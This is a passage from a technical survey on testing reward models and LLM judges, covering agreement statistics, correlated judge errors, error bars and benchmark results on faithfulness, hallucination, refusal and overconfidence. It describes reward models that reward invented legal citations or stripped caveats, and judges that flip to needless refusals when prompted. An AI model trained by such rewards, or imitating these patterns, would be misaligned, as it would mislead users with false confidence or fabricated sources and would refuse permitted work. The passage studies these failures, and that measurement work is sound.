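Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing judges because it stays the same when one class becomes rarer. In their simulations, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a set of models 75% of the time, against 68% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy. They also say that plain accuracy is suitable for pairwise comparisons because the labels there are balanced. That is true if the classes are "first response wins" and "second response wins", because a random draw decides the order,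 but not if they are "trained model wins" and "base model wins". In the first column of the table, balanced accuracy by position would be about 75% and would not reveal the problem.

Cohen's kappa also shows that this reward model's agreement is no better than chance, since kappa is 0 in both groups. But kappa falls when one side wins much more often than the other, just as it fell for faithfulness in LegalRewardBench because the labels were unbalanced. A reward model that is right on 80% of each side's wins has a kappa of 0.60 when the sides win equally often and 0.35 when one side wins 90% of the time.

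Balanced accuracy can understate how well a reward model tracks the judge, because it ignores the size of the lead. Suppose the trained response leads by an average of 3 points when the judge prefers it and 2 when the judge doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The reward model still picks the trained response almost every time, so balanced accuracy stays at 50%, but AUC is 92%. This bias amounts to a constant bonus for the trained model's style. It would largely cancel when training compares two of that model's own responses, so the reward model might still be useful.

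Franzone and colleagues found a nearly pure case of the one-sided pattern. They had Ministral-8B, a small open language model, score "Yes" and "No" conclusions to 500 questions about US housing law, with the relevant statute supplied. It was right on 100% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose correct answer was no. Its plain accuracy of 54.2% could be mistaken for a weak signal, but its balanced accuracy was 50.2%, about chance. After DPO training on pairs that reward grounded answers, it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the no questions, so it did worse on the first group but much better overall.

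### A judge that makes more mistakes in one group

Let a be the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, and q the share that the judge does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

$$\text{agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs, both with and without unsupported content. If the judge is right on 90% of pairs without it, agreement there is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. If the judge is right on only 75% of pairs with it, agreement is 0.60 + 0.05 = 65%, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge's lower accuracy.

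Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which allows the judge different error rates on correct and incorrect responses. Solving the simple version for a gives

$$a = \frac{\text{agreement} + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

and this recovers 80% from both 74% and 65%. The correction needs a separate q for each group, from the hand-checked sample. If the tester averages the two and uses 0.825 throughout, the formula returns 87% and 73%. The false gap has grown from 9 points to 14.

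*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same mistake in comparisons between two language models. On biology questions, both judges tested were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying a single correction to both models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. In a simulation where the judge was poor and this difference was large, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

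Even the right correction adds a lot of uncertainty. With 1,000 pairs in the second group, the 65% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If q comes from 100 separately audited pairs, the corrected 80% has a margin of about 12 points, because the formula magnifies the uncertainty in both the 65% and q. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that includes both sources of error. Treating q as known would make the interval far too narrow.

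Shared errors push agreement the other way. If ρ is the correlation between the reward model's errors and the judge's, agreement rises by

$$2\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,q(1-q)}$$

In the second group, a correlation of 0.26 would raise agreement by 9 points, back to 74%, so the results would not show the judge's extra mistakes. A correlation of 0.56 would raise agreement to 84%, and the reward model would seem to do better on the pairs with unsupported content.

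These are realistic values for pairs of judges. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. A reward model's errors may overlap with a judge's more or less than this, and the overlap can only be measured with an audit.

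Factual questions provide similar evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Using one model's answers as the answer key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied them, particularly those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. A reward model built from a weaker model related to the judge could be overrated in the same way.

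### How many pairs a difference needs

The last explanation for the nine-point gap is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For an agreement rate p on n separate pairs, and for the difference between two groups,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

| Pairs in each group | Standard error of the 9-point gap | 95% interval |
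| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.5 points | −4 to 22 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 5 to 13 |

With 100 pairs in each group, a gap of at least nine points in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. With about 200 pairs per group, the edge of the confidence interval would be at zero, but a real nine-point gap would reach significance only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time takes about 400 pairs per group. More pairs don't reduce the judge's errors, so even at 1,000 pairs per group, where the gap is statistically significant, it could come entirely from those errors.

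The simple formula is unreliable for small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. Franzone and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which are more reliable in these cases. Suppose a reward model gets 9 of the 12 faithfulness pairs in LegalRewardBench's test split right. The simple interval runs from just over 50% to about 99%, so it seems to rule out guessing, which would get 50% right on average. The Wilson interval runs from 47% to 91%, so guessing remains a possible explanation.

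Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt are not, and neither are questions about the same passage. Miller found that grouping related questions in the calculation tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. For a test of reward models, the simplest remedy is to resample whole prompts with all their pairs, recompute Δ each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

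Several judges' votes on the same pair are not separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of 100-pair samples and had ten judges compare a better response with a worse one in each pair. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was counted once.

A tester who compares two reward models on the same pairs has an advantage, because both will tend to fail on the same hard pairs. The margin then depends on

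$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{corr}\cdot SE_1 SE_2}$$

where corr is the correlation between their records of right and wrong. If two reward models score 74% and 65% on the same 100 pairs and the correlation is 0.5, the margin shrinks from 13 points to 9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this analysis generally, since it costs nothing. It does less for Δ, whose two groups contain different pairs. The tester can use it there only on prompts that supply pairs to both groups.

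### What the size of a lead adds

Pairwise accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the better response leads by 0.01 or by 5 in reward. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better response wins 88% of the time with a lead of 2 and 55% with a lead of 0.2. If unsupported content cut every lead from 2 to 0.2, accuracy wouldn't change, but most of the training signal would be gone.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, built a test around these predicted probabilities. They score each pair before and after a change, such as added typos or a new format, and record how far the probability for the preferred response falls. To check whether the average fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual falls many times and count how often the new average is at least as large as the observed one. They also divide the average fall by its standard deviation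 to get an effect size, and count a reward model as unsuitable only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set beforehand. They correct for the extra false alarms that come from testing ten kinds of change. The same method would work for an invented detail edited into one response of each pair, with the usual caution about induced errors.

A reward model can rank every right answer above a wrong one and still score the right answers too far apart. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and a wrong answer 1. "Red" then leads "green" by 3, while "green" leads the wrong answer by only 1, so training would push harder towards "red" than away from the mistake. Malik and colleagues therefore score these questions partly on whether the gap between right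 and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

### What to report

A reader can check a claimed difference only if the tester publishes more than two percentages. For each group of pairs, the report should give:

- **Counts.** The number of prompts and pairs, with ties and discarded pairs listed separately.
- **Both directions of error.** A two-by-two table of the reward model's picks against the judge's, with the trained model and the base model as the classes. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa all follow from these four numbers.
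- **Score margins.** The typical lead on pairs ordered correctly and on pairs ordered wrongly. Reward models use different scales, so the leads need dividing by the usual spread of scores among responses to one prompt.
- **Length-matched results.** Agreement on pairs of similar length, alongside the split by which response is longer. If a language model's log-probabilities supply the scores, the report should specify whether they are sums or averages.
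- **Intervals.** A 95% interval for each agreement rate and for Δ, with whole prompts as the unit of resampling. The judge's audited error rate in each group belongs beside them, with its own interval.

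## Results when a source text or image is supplied

When the prompt contains the evidence, a reward model has the information needed to detect unsupported claims. Several benchmarks since late 2024 have tested how well reward models use that evidence. Most models fairly often score the more faithful of two answers higher, but far fewer score a refusal higher when the evidence contains no answer.

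### ContextualJudgeBench

ContextualJudgeBench, whose labels LegalRewardBench adapted, is the most detailed of these tests. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,000 pairs of responses to questions and summarisation requests, with source texts averaging about 1,000 tokens. They first check whether a refusal is justified, then compare faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in that order.

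People seem to weigh factuality, completeness and conciseness in roughly that order. In 411 pairs of summaries, the one human raters preferred overall was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, more complete in 89% and more concise in 74%.

There are eight splits of about 250 pairs, and the pairs in each split differ on one criterion.

| Splits | Preferred response | Rejected response |
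| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, answerable question | the original dataset's answer | a refusal that a model wrote on request |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | a refusal that a model wrote on request | an answer from a model with orders not to decline |
| Faithfulness, questions | the dataset's answer, or one that people rated faithful | an unfaithful answer that a model wrote on request, or one in which people found errors |
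| Faithfulness, summaries | a summary that people rated more faithful | one that they rated less faithful |
| Completeness (questions, summaries) | a faithful response with the key details | a faithful response that leaves some out |
| Conciseness (questions, summaries) | a faithful and complete response | one with padding, such as long quotations from the source |

One question in the unanswerable split asks how many feet lower New Hampshire's largest lake is than Lake Kanasatka, but the source gives no elevations. Both the preferred and rejected responses point this out, but the rejected one then estimates both elevations and concludes that the difference is about 6 feet.

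Xu and colleagues' main measure counts a judge as right only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%. Order doesn't affect scalar reward models, so guessing scores 50% for them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest, at 55.3%. SFRJudge-70B, the best of the models trained specifically as judges, scored 51.4%, and GPT-4o scored 45.8%.

The next table uses the judges' accuracy with the responses shown in a single order, so that chance is 50% for every system. Xu and colleagues used whichever order gave the higher average, which slightly overstates the judges' accuracy. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) measured the four scalar reward models. MiniCheck, a faithfulness detector, also scores responses one at a time.

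| Model | Type | All splits | Refusal, answerable | Refusal, unanswerable | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | general model as judge | 66.2% | 97.6% | 54.0% | 90.0% | 66.8% |
| SFRJudge-70B | trained judge | 62.1% | 92.4% | 46.0% | 75.6% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general model as judge | 60.0% | 94.8% | 59.2% | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | scalar | 59.7% | 88.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
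| Skywork-Reward 8B | scalar | 59.4% | 92.8% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | scalar | 57.0% | 84.4% | 31.2% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | scalar | 50.1% | 78.8% | 12.4% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| MiniCheck-7B | detector | – | 93.6% | 20.4% | 83.2% | 70.4% |

The two refusal columns are meaningful only as an average, which is 50% for a model that always prefers an answer to a refusal. The smaller Skywork model averages 50.4% and the smaller InternLM2 model 45.6%, so neither shows any ability to tell a justified refusal from a needless one. Their larger versions average 56% and 58%, compared with 76% for o1 and 77% for DeepSeek-R1. Even MiniCheck, which was designed to check claims against a source, averages only 57%. The amount of preference data doesn't explain the differences, since the InternLM2 models were trained on 2.4 million pairs and the Skywork models on 80,000.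 Reward models that Coman and colleagues trained on pairs with retrieved documents score much higher, up to 75.2% over all splits.

Xu and colleagues' own table lists the smaller Skywork model at 59.2% on unanswerable questions, but the model's row is identical to DeepSeek-R1's, so the figure is almost certainly a copying mistake. For the larger Skywork model, the two papers report similar scores (20.8% and 23.2%).

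Telling a judge what to look for can reverse its preference without improving its judgement. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave each judge only the criterion that mattered for the split, and counted a judgement as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders. The trained judge Selene-8B fell from 74.4% to 8.4% on answerable questions and rose from 26.4% to 88.4% on unanswerable ones. It had switched from preferring answers to preferring refusals, and the sum of the two scores hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B favoured refusals even more strongly, scoring 0% on answerable questions and 93.6% on unanswerable ones. The instruction made almost no difference to o1. Scalar reward models have no prompt for such an instruction, so they keep whatever preference they learned in training.

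The general-purpose judges here are about two years old, and current models would probably score higher. The scalar results matter more for this question because developers most often train against scalar reward models.

### Faithfulness compared with other criteria

The scalar reward models do reasonably well on faithfulness alone. ContextualJudgeBench doesn't measure Δ, but its splits allow a rough estimate. Both responses in a completeness pair are faithful, so these pairs can serve as the pairs without unsupported content. The four scalar reward models correctly order 58% to 69% of the completeness pairs and 68% to 71% of the faithfulness pairs, averaged over questions and summaries. Subtracting each model's faithfulness accuracy from its completeness accuracy gives a Δ near zero for the Skywork models and around −10 points for the InternLM2 models.

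In these results, unsupported content doesn't make ranking harder, but the comparison favors the reward models. A missing detail can be harder to notice than an invented one, and many of the unfaithful answers to questions are induced errors, which Malik and colleagues found easier to detect than natural ones.

Every model in the table scores 4 to 23 points lower on the faithfulness of summaries than on the faithfulness of answers. This may be because all the rejected summaries contain natural errors, which people had marked. Two other differences could also explain the drop. The source texts for summaries are about four times as long (1,754 tokens on average, against 414), and the preferred summaries may also contain errors, though fewer.

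Judges sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations behind six judges' correct verdicts and check whether the judge had used the intended criterion. When they counted only the verdicts that passed this check, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop was on completeness and conciseness, so the faithfulness and refusal scores are more trustworthy than the rest. Panels of three judges rarely scored higher than their best member alone.

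### Language models that stand in for reward models

In September 2026, Franzone and colleagues published results for 18 untuned models on a test set of 373 ContextualJudgeBench pairs. Fifteen were open-weight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and each response's score was its summed log-probability. The other three are listed as "specialist reward models", but only Skywork-Reward 8B is clearly scalar. Franzone and colleagues also list Selene and SFR-Judge as scalar, but Xu and colleagues describe both as judges that write out their verdicts. Selene is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its results are within about 4 points of that model's on every split, so its response scores may be log-probabilities too.

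| Split | 15 language models, log-probability | Skywork-Reward 8B | Selene-8B | SFR-Judge-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All splits | 54–62% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Refusal, answerable | 74–93% | 70% | 89% | 57% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 20–36% | 2% | 32% | 50% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 66–78% | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 46–59% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Each split has only about 50 pairs, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The pattern across fifteen models is stronger evidence. They all score close to chance overall, and size makes little difference. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 55.4%, and the largest, with 9 billion, scored 54.3%.

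Answers and justified refusals have almost the same average length on this benchmark's unanswerable questions (63 and 64 tokens), so the tendency of summed log-probabilities to favour short responses doesn't explain why these models prefer the answers. Xu and colleagues had asked for refusals that spell out what is missing, and such refusals may be less predictable than answers that reuse the source's words.

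The same score would favour nearly every abstention in LegalRewardBench, because justified abstentions there are far shorter than the answers they compete with. Whether this method appears to answer or refuse too readily therefore depends on the length of the test's refusals.

The same model's score can also vary considerably between papers. The smaller Skywork model scored 46.3% in Franzone and colleagues' paper and 59.4% in Coman and colleagues' paper. Sampling error on 373 pairs is only about 5 points either way, so a different model version or prompt format is the more likely cause.

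### RAG-RewardBench

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *RAG-RewardBench* from questions in 18 datasets. They retrieved documents with six search methods and had 24 language models write responses. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) rated each response. The researchers dropped the prompts with the least consistent ratings, then kept 1,485 pairs whose average ratings differed by one to two points. In December 2024, they tested 45 reward models, including general language models used as judges. The best, Skywork-Critic-70B, ranked 78.3% of the pairs in the same order as the raters.

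Many apparent errors remain, but some are probably mistakes in the labels. The four models whose combined ratings produced the labels were also among the 45 tested, and individually they matched the labels on only 59.5% to 69.2% of pairs. This may be partly because the task changed: they rated responses on detailed scales to make the labels but only picked a winner in the test. Still, the top reward model matched the labels more often than any of the four did. A check on 300 pairs found a correlation of 0.84 between the labels and a human annotator's preferences.

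The benchmark has a subset for abstention, with questions that the retrieved documents can't answer. Guessing scores 50% on both of the tests in this table:

| Scalar reward model | RAG-RewardBench, abstention | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 71.4% | 31.2% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 70.5% | 8.0% |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 66.4% | 12.4% |

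The same reward models do well on Jin and colleagues' test and very poorly on ContextualJudgeBench, most likely because the tests pair responses differently. In every ContextualJudgeBench pair, one response refuses and the other answers. Jin and colleagues chose pairs by the gap in ratings, which doesn't guarantee that either response abstains. Both responses could be attempts to answer, one more cautious or less wrong than the other, and a reward model could rank them correctly without ever preferring a refusal to an answer. The failure on ContextualJudgeBench is more informative because every pair there requires a choice between a refusal and an answer.

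A second subset tests how reward models deal with conflicting documents. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write false documents, and the preferred response is the one that sticks to the true facts. Unlike the other subsets, this one is closer to a test of factuality than of faithfulness. Skywork-Reward 27B scored 67.9% on it and 82.9% on abstention, while Skywork-Critic-70B scored 83.2% on it and 74.2% on abstention.

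Citations were the hardest part for many models. Average accuracy was about 10 points lower on pairs decided by missing or excessive citations than on pairs about general helpfulness. Skywork-Critic-70B ranked only 68.1% of the citation pairs correctly.

Language models that rank responses by their probability are close to chance in both benchmarks. In RAG-RewardBench, Mixtral-8x7B scores 54.4% and Tülu 3 8B scores 55.1%.

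### Long sources

Accuracy falls as the source gets longer on both ContextualJudgeBench and a later benchmark, but at different rates. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four generative reward models on sources of up to 128,000 tokens. With sources under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B was right on nearly all questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four were below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

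Some of that collapse occurred because models failed to produce a verdict. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% at 128,000 tokens on one of the two tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Tang and colleagues report that models often ignored the required output format when the input was long. The labels are also crude, since they come from automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A reward model can be marked wrong for preferring a faithful summary that is worded differently from the reference.

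The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that long sources lower judges' scores mainly when the responses are also long. On the shortest responses, six strong judges averaged 64% when the source had more than about 1,000 tokens and 57% when it was very short. On responses of more than 256 tokens, they averaged 58% with the shortest sources and 21% with the longest, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on this measure. The mix of tasks may exaggerate the drop, because the pairs that test conciseness have the longest responses and some of the lowest scores.

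### Images as the source

Factually Augmented RLHF (2023), an early attempt to supply a reward model with evidence, gave it facts about the image, such as human-written captions, so that it didn't have to rely on its own reading of the image. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how often models' captions mention objects that aren't in the image: 38.1% for the resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, and 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gap doesn't measure what the added facts contributed, because LLaVA-RLHF wasn't trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It also doesn't show how well the reward model ranked responses.

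Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, tested ranking directly with 1,250 pairs of responses, 749 of which concern hallucinations about an image. They kept a hallucination pair only if four small models all picked the wrong response, and then had people remove pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels. Choosing pairs this way makes low scores inevitable for small models. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, got 19.1% of these pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing, but this isn't evidence that it does worse than guessing on ordinary pairs. The 72-billion-parameter version got 32.8%, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

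Models trained to judge have since done much better on the hallucination pairs. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 79.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward, and *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 93.1% for its own model, Proxy-GRM, against 85.7% for the earlier R1-Reward. The R1-Reward figure needs some caution because the model's scores on the benchmark's three parts, weighted by the number of pairs, imply an overall accuracy of 77%, while the published overall accuracy is 71.9%.

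Reward models with similar overall scores can have very different hallucination scores. *BaseReward* (2025) lists IXC-2.5-Reward at 84.7% on general requests and 62.5% on hallucinations, and R1-Reward at 63.8% and 85.7%. Their averages across the benchmark's three parts differ by less than 2 points.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) produced the same effect on purpose. Two small reward models were trained to prefer real image captions to copies with a changed detail, such as a colour. One learned from changes that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect, and the other from changes it couldn't. The two models scored nearly the same on *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a general benchmark of 5,150 expert-labelled items, but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

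Benchmark accuracy may not predict how useful a reward model is, either. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between accuracy on their multi-step reasoning pairs and the improvement from letting a reward model choose among 32 answers. For VL-RewardBench, Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 on a set of exam questions. But in the 2026 experiments on images, the benchmark ranking did not predict which reward model chose best among 16 responses. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained a reward model on errors from the model whose captions it had to rank. The captions it then chose contained an invented object 5.1 percentage points less often than the captioning model's usual output, even though the retrained reward model scored lower than before on every benchmark.

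## Results when claims must be checked against the world

Without a source text, a reward model can judge a claim only by what it learned in training and by how the response is written. The best reward models now do well on ordinary factual questions, but their accuracy varies widely with the kind of unsupported content. They seem to be weakest when a response is more confident than the evidence justifies, or when the wrong answer is more detailed than the right one.

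### RewardBench 2's Factuality subset

The 475 items in this subset use prompts from real chats and responses from nine language models. Each item has four responses, one of them accurate, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues kept only the roughly 70% of items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about which response was accurate. Apart from spot checks by the researchers, the labels therefore depend on the information those two models had in 2024 and early 2025.

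When the benchmark came out in 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, and the best reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 81.3%. Their updated results add newer models and raise the top score to 87.2%.

| Model | Type | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | language model as judge | 82.7% |
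| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar, trained for the paper | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | scalar | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model as judge | 75.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 74.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | language model as judge | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 69.9% |

If the rewards follow bell curves of equal width, 84.6% accuracy on sets of four corresponds to about 93% on pairs, and 69.9% corresponds to about 85%.

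Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the subset, even though every item in it is one on which the model had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate. The test instead asked for the best response or for a rating from 1 to 10. Some of the drop may be random variation between runs, but the rest suggests that a model can identify the accurate answer and still rank another higher when asked about overall quality.

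### How far the labels can be trusted

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in 380 of the Factuality items and in several other benchmarks. (Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.) They had 114 models answer every item and estimated each model's general ability. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, so a label they match less often is probably wrong.

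The method flagged 37 of the 380 items, or 10%. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 rated the labels of 81% of flagged items wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. This check isn't fully independent, because GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose answers triggered the flags. If many strong models give the same wrong answer, the method will flag a correct label.

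Doubtful labels may affect the scores near the top of the table. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. If those rates hold for Factuality, where a tenth of the items are flagged, agreeing with doubtful labels more often than its peers adds about 4 points to the model's score. Without those points, it would score about 81% and no longer be ahead of Claude Opus 4. Land and Bikel suggest that its very large training set may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it towards them. They couldn't check either explanation because the training data isn't public.

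Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork, and concluded that Tulu is better for factuality. With the same starting language model, training on Tulu alone gave Factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher than training on Skywork alone. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses in the Tulu data and labelled the test, so some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's preferences, including its mistakes.

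Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. Scores on RewardBench 2's Factuality subset predicted the quality of the chosen responses better than scores on its five other subsets did. The overall RewardBench 2 score predicted quality less well on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, than on most of the other benchmarks. So a high Factuality score may partly reflect general ability, and it doesn't guarantee that the reward model knows obscure facts.

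### RewardHackBench

RewardBench 2 mixes many kinds of error and reports one score for them. RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built to test a method of editing reward models, separates 13 kinds of fault. It has 1,203 pairs. In the 784 that concern law, policy and compliance, the rejected response is an edited copy of the preferred one:

1. Two lawyers admitted to the New York bar wrote or revised the questions and the good answers, starting from drafts by language models and from existing legal benchmarks.
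2. GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, keeping its length, structure and tone.
3. Three law students reviewed the pairs under a lawyer's supervision, and accepted, revised or rejected each one.

The edited answers have on average 1% more words than the originals. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether judges detect responses that don't follow instructions.

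Liu and colleagues set aside some of the professional pairs for developing their method and measured the pairwise accuracy of eight scalar reward models on the remaining 967. Three of the 13 subcategories involve fake or unsupported authority. In "made-up sources", the edited answer cites legal cases that don't exist. In "legalese padding", it keeps the same substance but uses heavier legal language, and in "citation inflation", it adds citations that don't support the point.

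| Reward model | Size | Made-up sources | Legalese padding | Citation inflation | Hedge stripping | All 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 33.9% | 87.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 93.5% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 43.5% | 66.7% | 53.7% | 21.4% | 74.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 85.5% | 84.1% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 82.8% |
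| RM-Mistral | 7B | 90.3% | 85.5% | 76.1% | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 85.5% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 83.9% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 40.0% | 71.8% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 98.4% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 77.1% | 79.9% |

The averages range from 67.5% to 84.1%, but scores within a single column can vary much more, from 34% to 98% on made-up sources. Each of the four columns covers only 60 to 70 pairs, which gives a margin of error of up to 12 points either way, so only large differences, such as the gap between those extremes, are meaningful.

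Only some of these faults are unsupported content as this test defines it. A made-up case clearly is, whereas legalese padding mostly changes the style. Citation inflation is in between, because many of the cited cases are real but wrongly presented as supporting the argument.

### Why removing a caveat creates an unsupported claim

In the hedge-stripping pairs, GPT-5-mini removed words such as "likely" and "generally", so the conclusion was stated as certain. The answer seems to contain nothing new, but evidence that supports the original claim may not support the stronger one. For example, if courts side with tenants in about 80% of cases of a certain kind, that supports "the tenant will likely win" but not "the tenant will win", which is false for about one tenant in five.

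Accuracy on pairs with an overconfident version ranged from 21% to 77% across the reward models. GRM-Llama-3.2, the least accurate, preferred the overconfident version almost four times out of five, so using it to train a language model would probably push that model to drop its caveats.

A grader that splits responses into claims can also miss overconfidence. If it records "the tenant is likely to win" as "the tenant wins", the hedged and unhedged answers yield the same claim. VeriScore's instruction to keep qualifiers should help if the extraction step follows it.

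### Good on invented authority, bad on overconfidence

FsfairX got 84% of the made-up-source pairs right but only 40% of the hedge-stripping pairs. The smallest Skywork model got 34% and 71%, respectively. A model's accuracy on one fault is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the other.

Part of the reason is how a scalar reward model computes its score. Its final layer multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of the response, h, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An edit therefore changes the reward by

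$$r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{original}} = w^{\top}\,(h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

where w is the list of weights. Adding a citation and removing a "likely" move h in different directions, and the same w can reward one move and penalise the other. Liu and colleagues measured this with the cosine between w and the average move, which is positive if the edit tends to raise the reward. For FsfairX it was +0.12 for hedge stripping and −0.15 for citation inflation. On the small set of pairs used for that measurement, FsfairX preferred the edited answer in 18 of 20 hedge-stripping pairs and 3 of 19 citation-inflation pairs.

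The reasons the weights have these signs are less certain. Raters may prefer direct answers, and their preference data would then train a reward model to penalize caveats. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility, so their data may have had the opposite effect. Invented citations also leave more traces that can affect a reward model's score.

The paper's sample pair shows how this can work. A tenant asks about defences against eviction and what procedural steps to take. The edited answer cites an invented Pennsylvania decision and a section of California's civil code, although the question names no state. It also leaves out several steps that the original recommends, such as filing a response with the court and attending hearings, presumably to make room for the citations. A reward model could prefer the original because it is more complete, or because the mixture of states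 looks wrong, without any idea whether the case exists. High scores on made-up sources may therefore overstate how well reward models recognise invention. (Length could pull the other way for some models. Word counts nearly match, but citations break into many tokens, so these edited answers were around 40 tokens longer in the sets where Liu and colleagues counted them.)

Errors that clash with the rest of the answer seem to be the easiest to detect. In another subcategory, GPT-5-mini switched which party has the burden of proof but kept the legal standards, citations and outcome. Six of the eight reward models ranked every pair correctly, and the other two ranked 87% and 89% correctly. That edit can make an answer contradict itself, so a reward model may be able to detect the error without legal knowledge.

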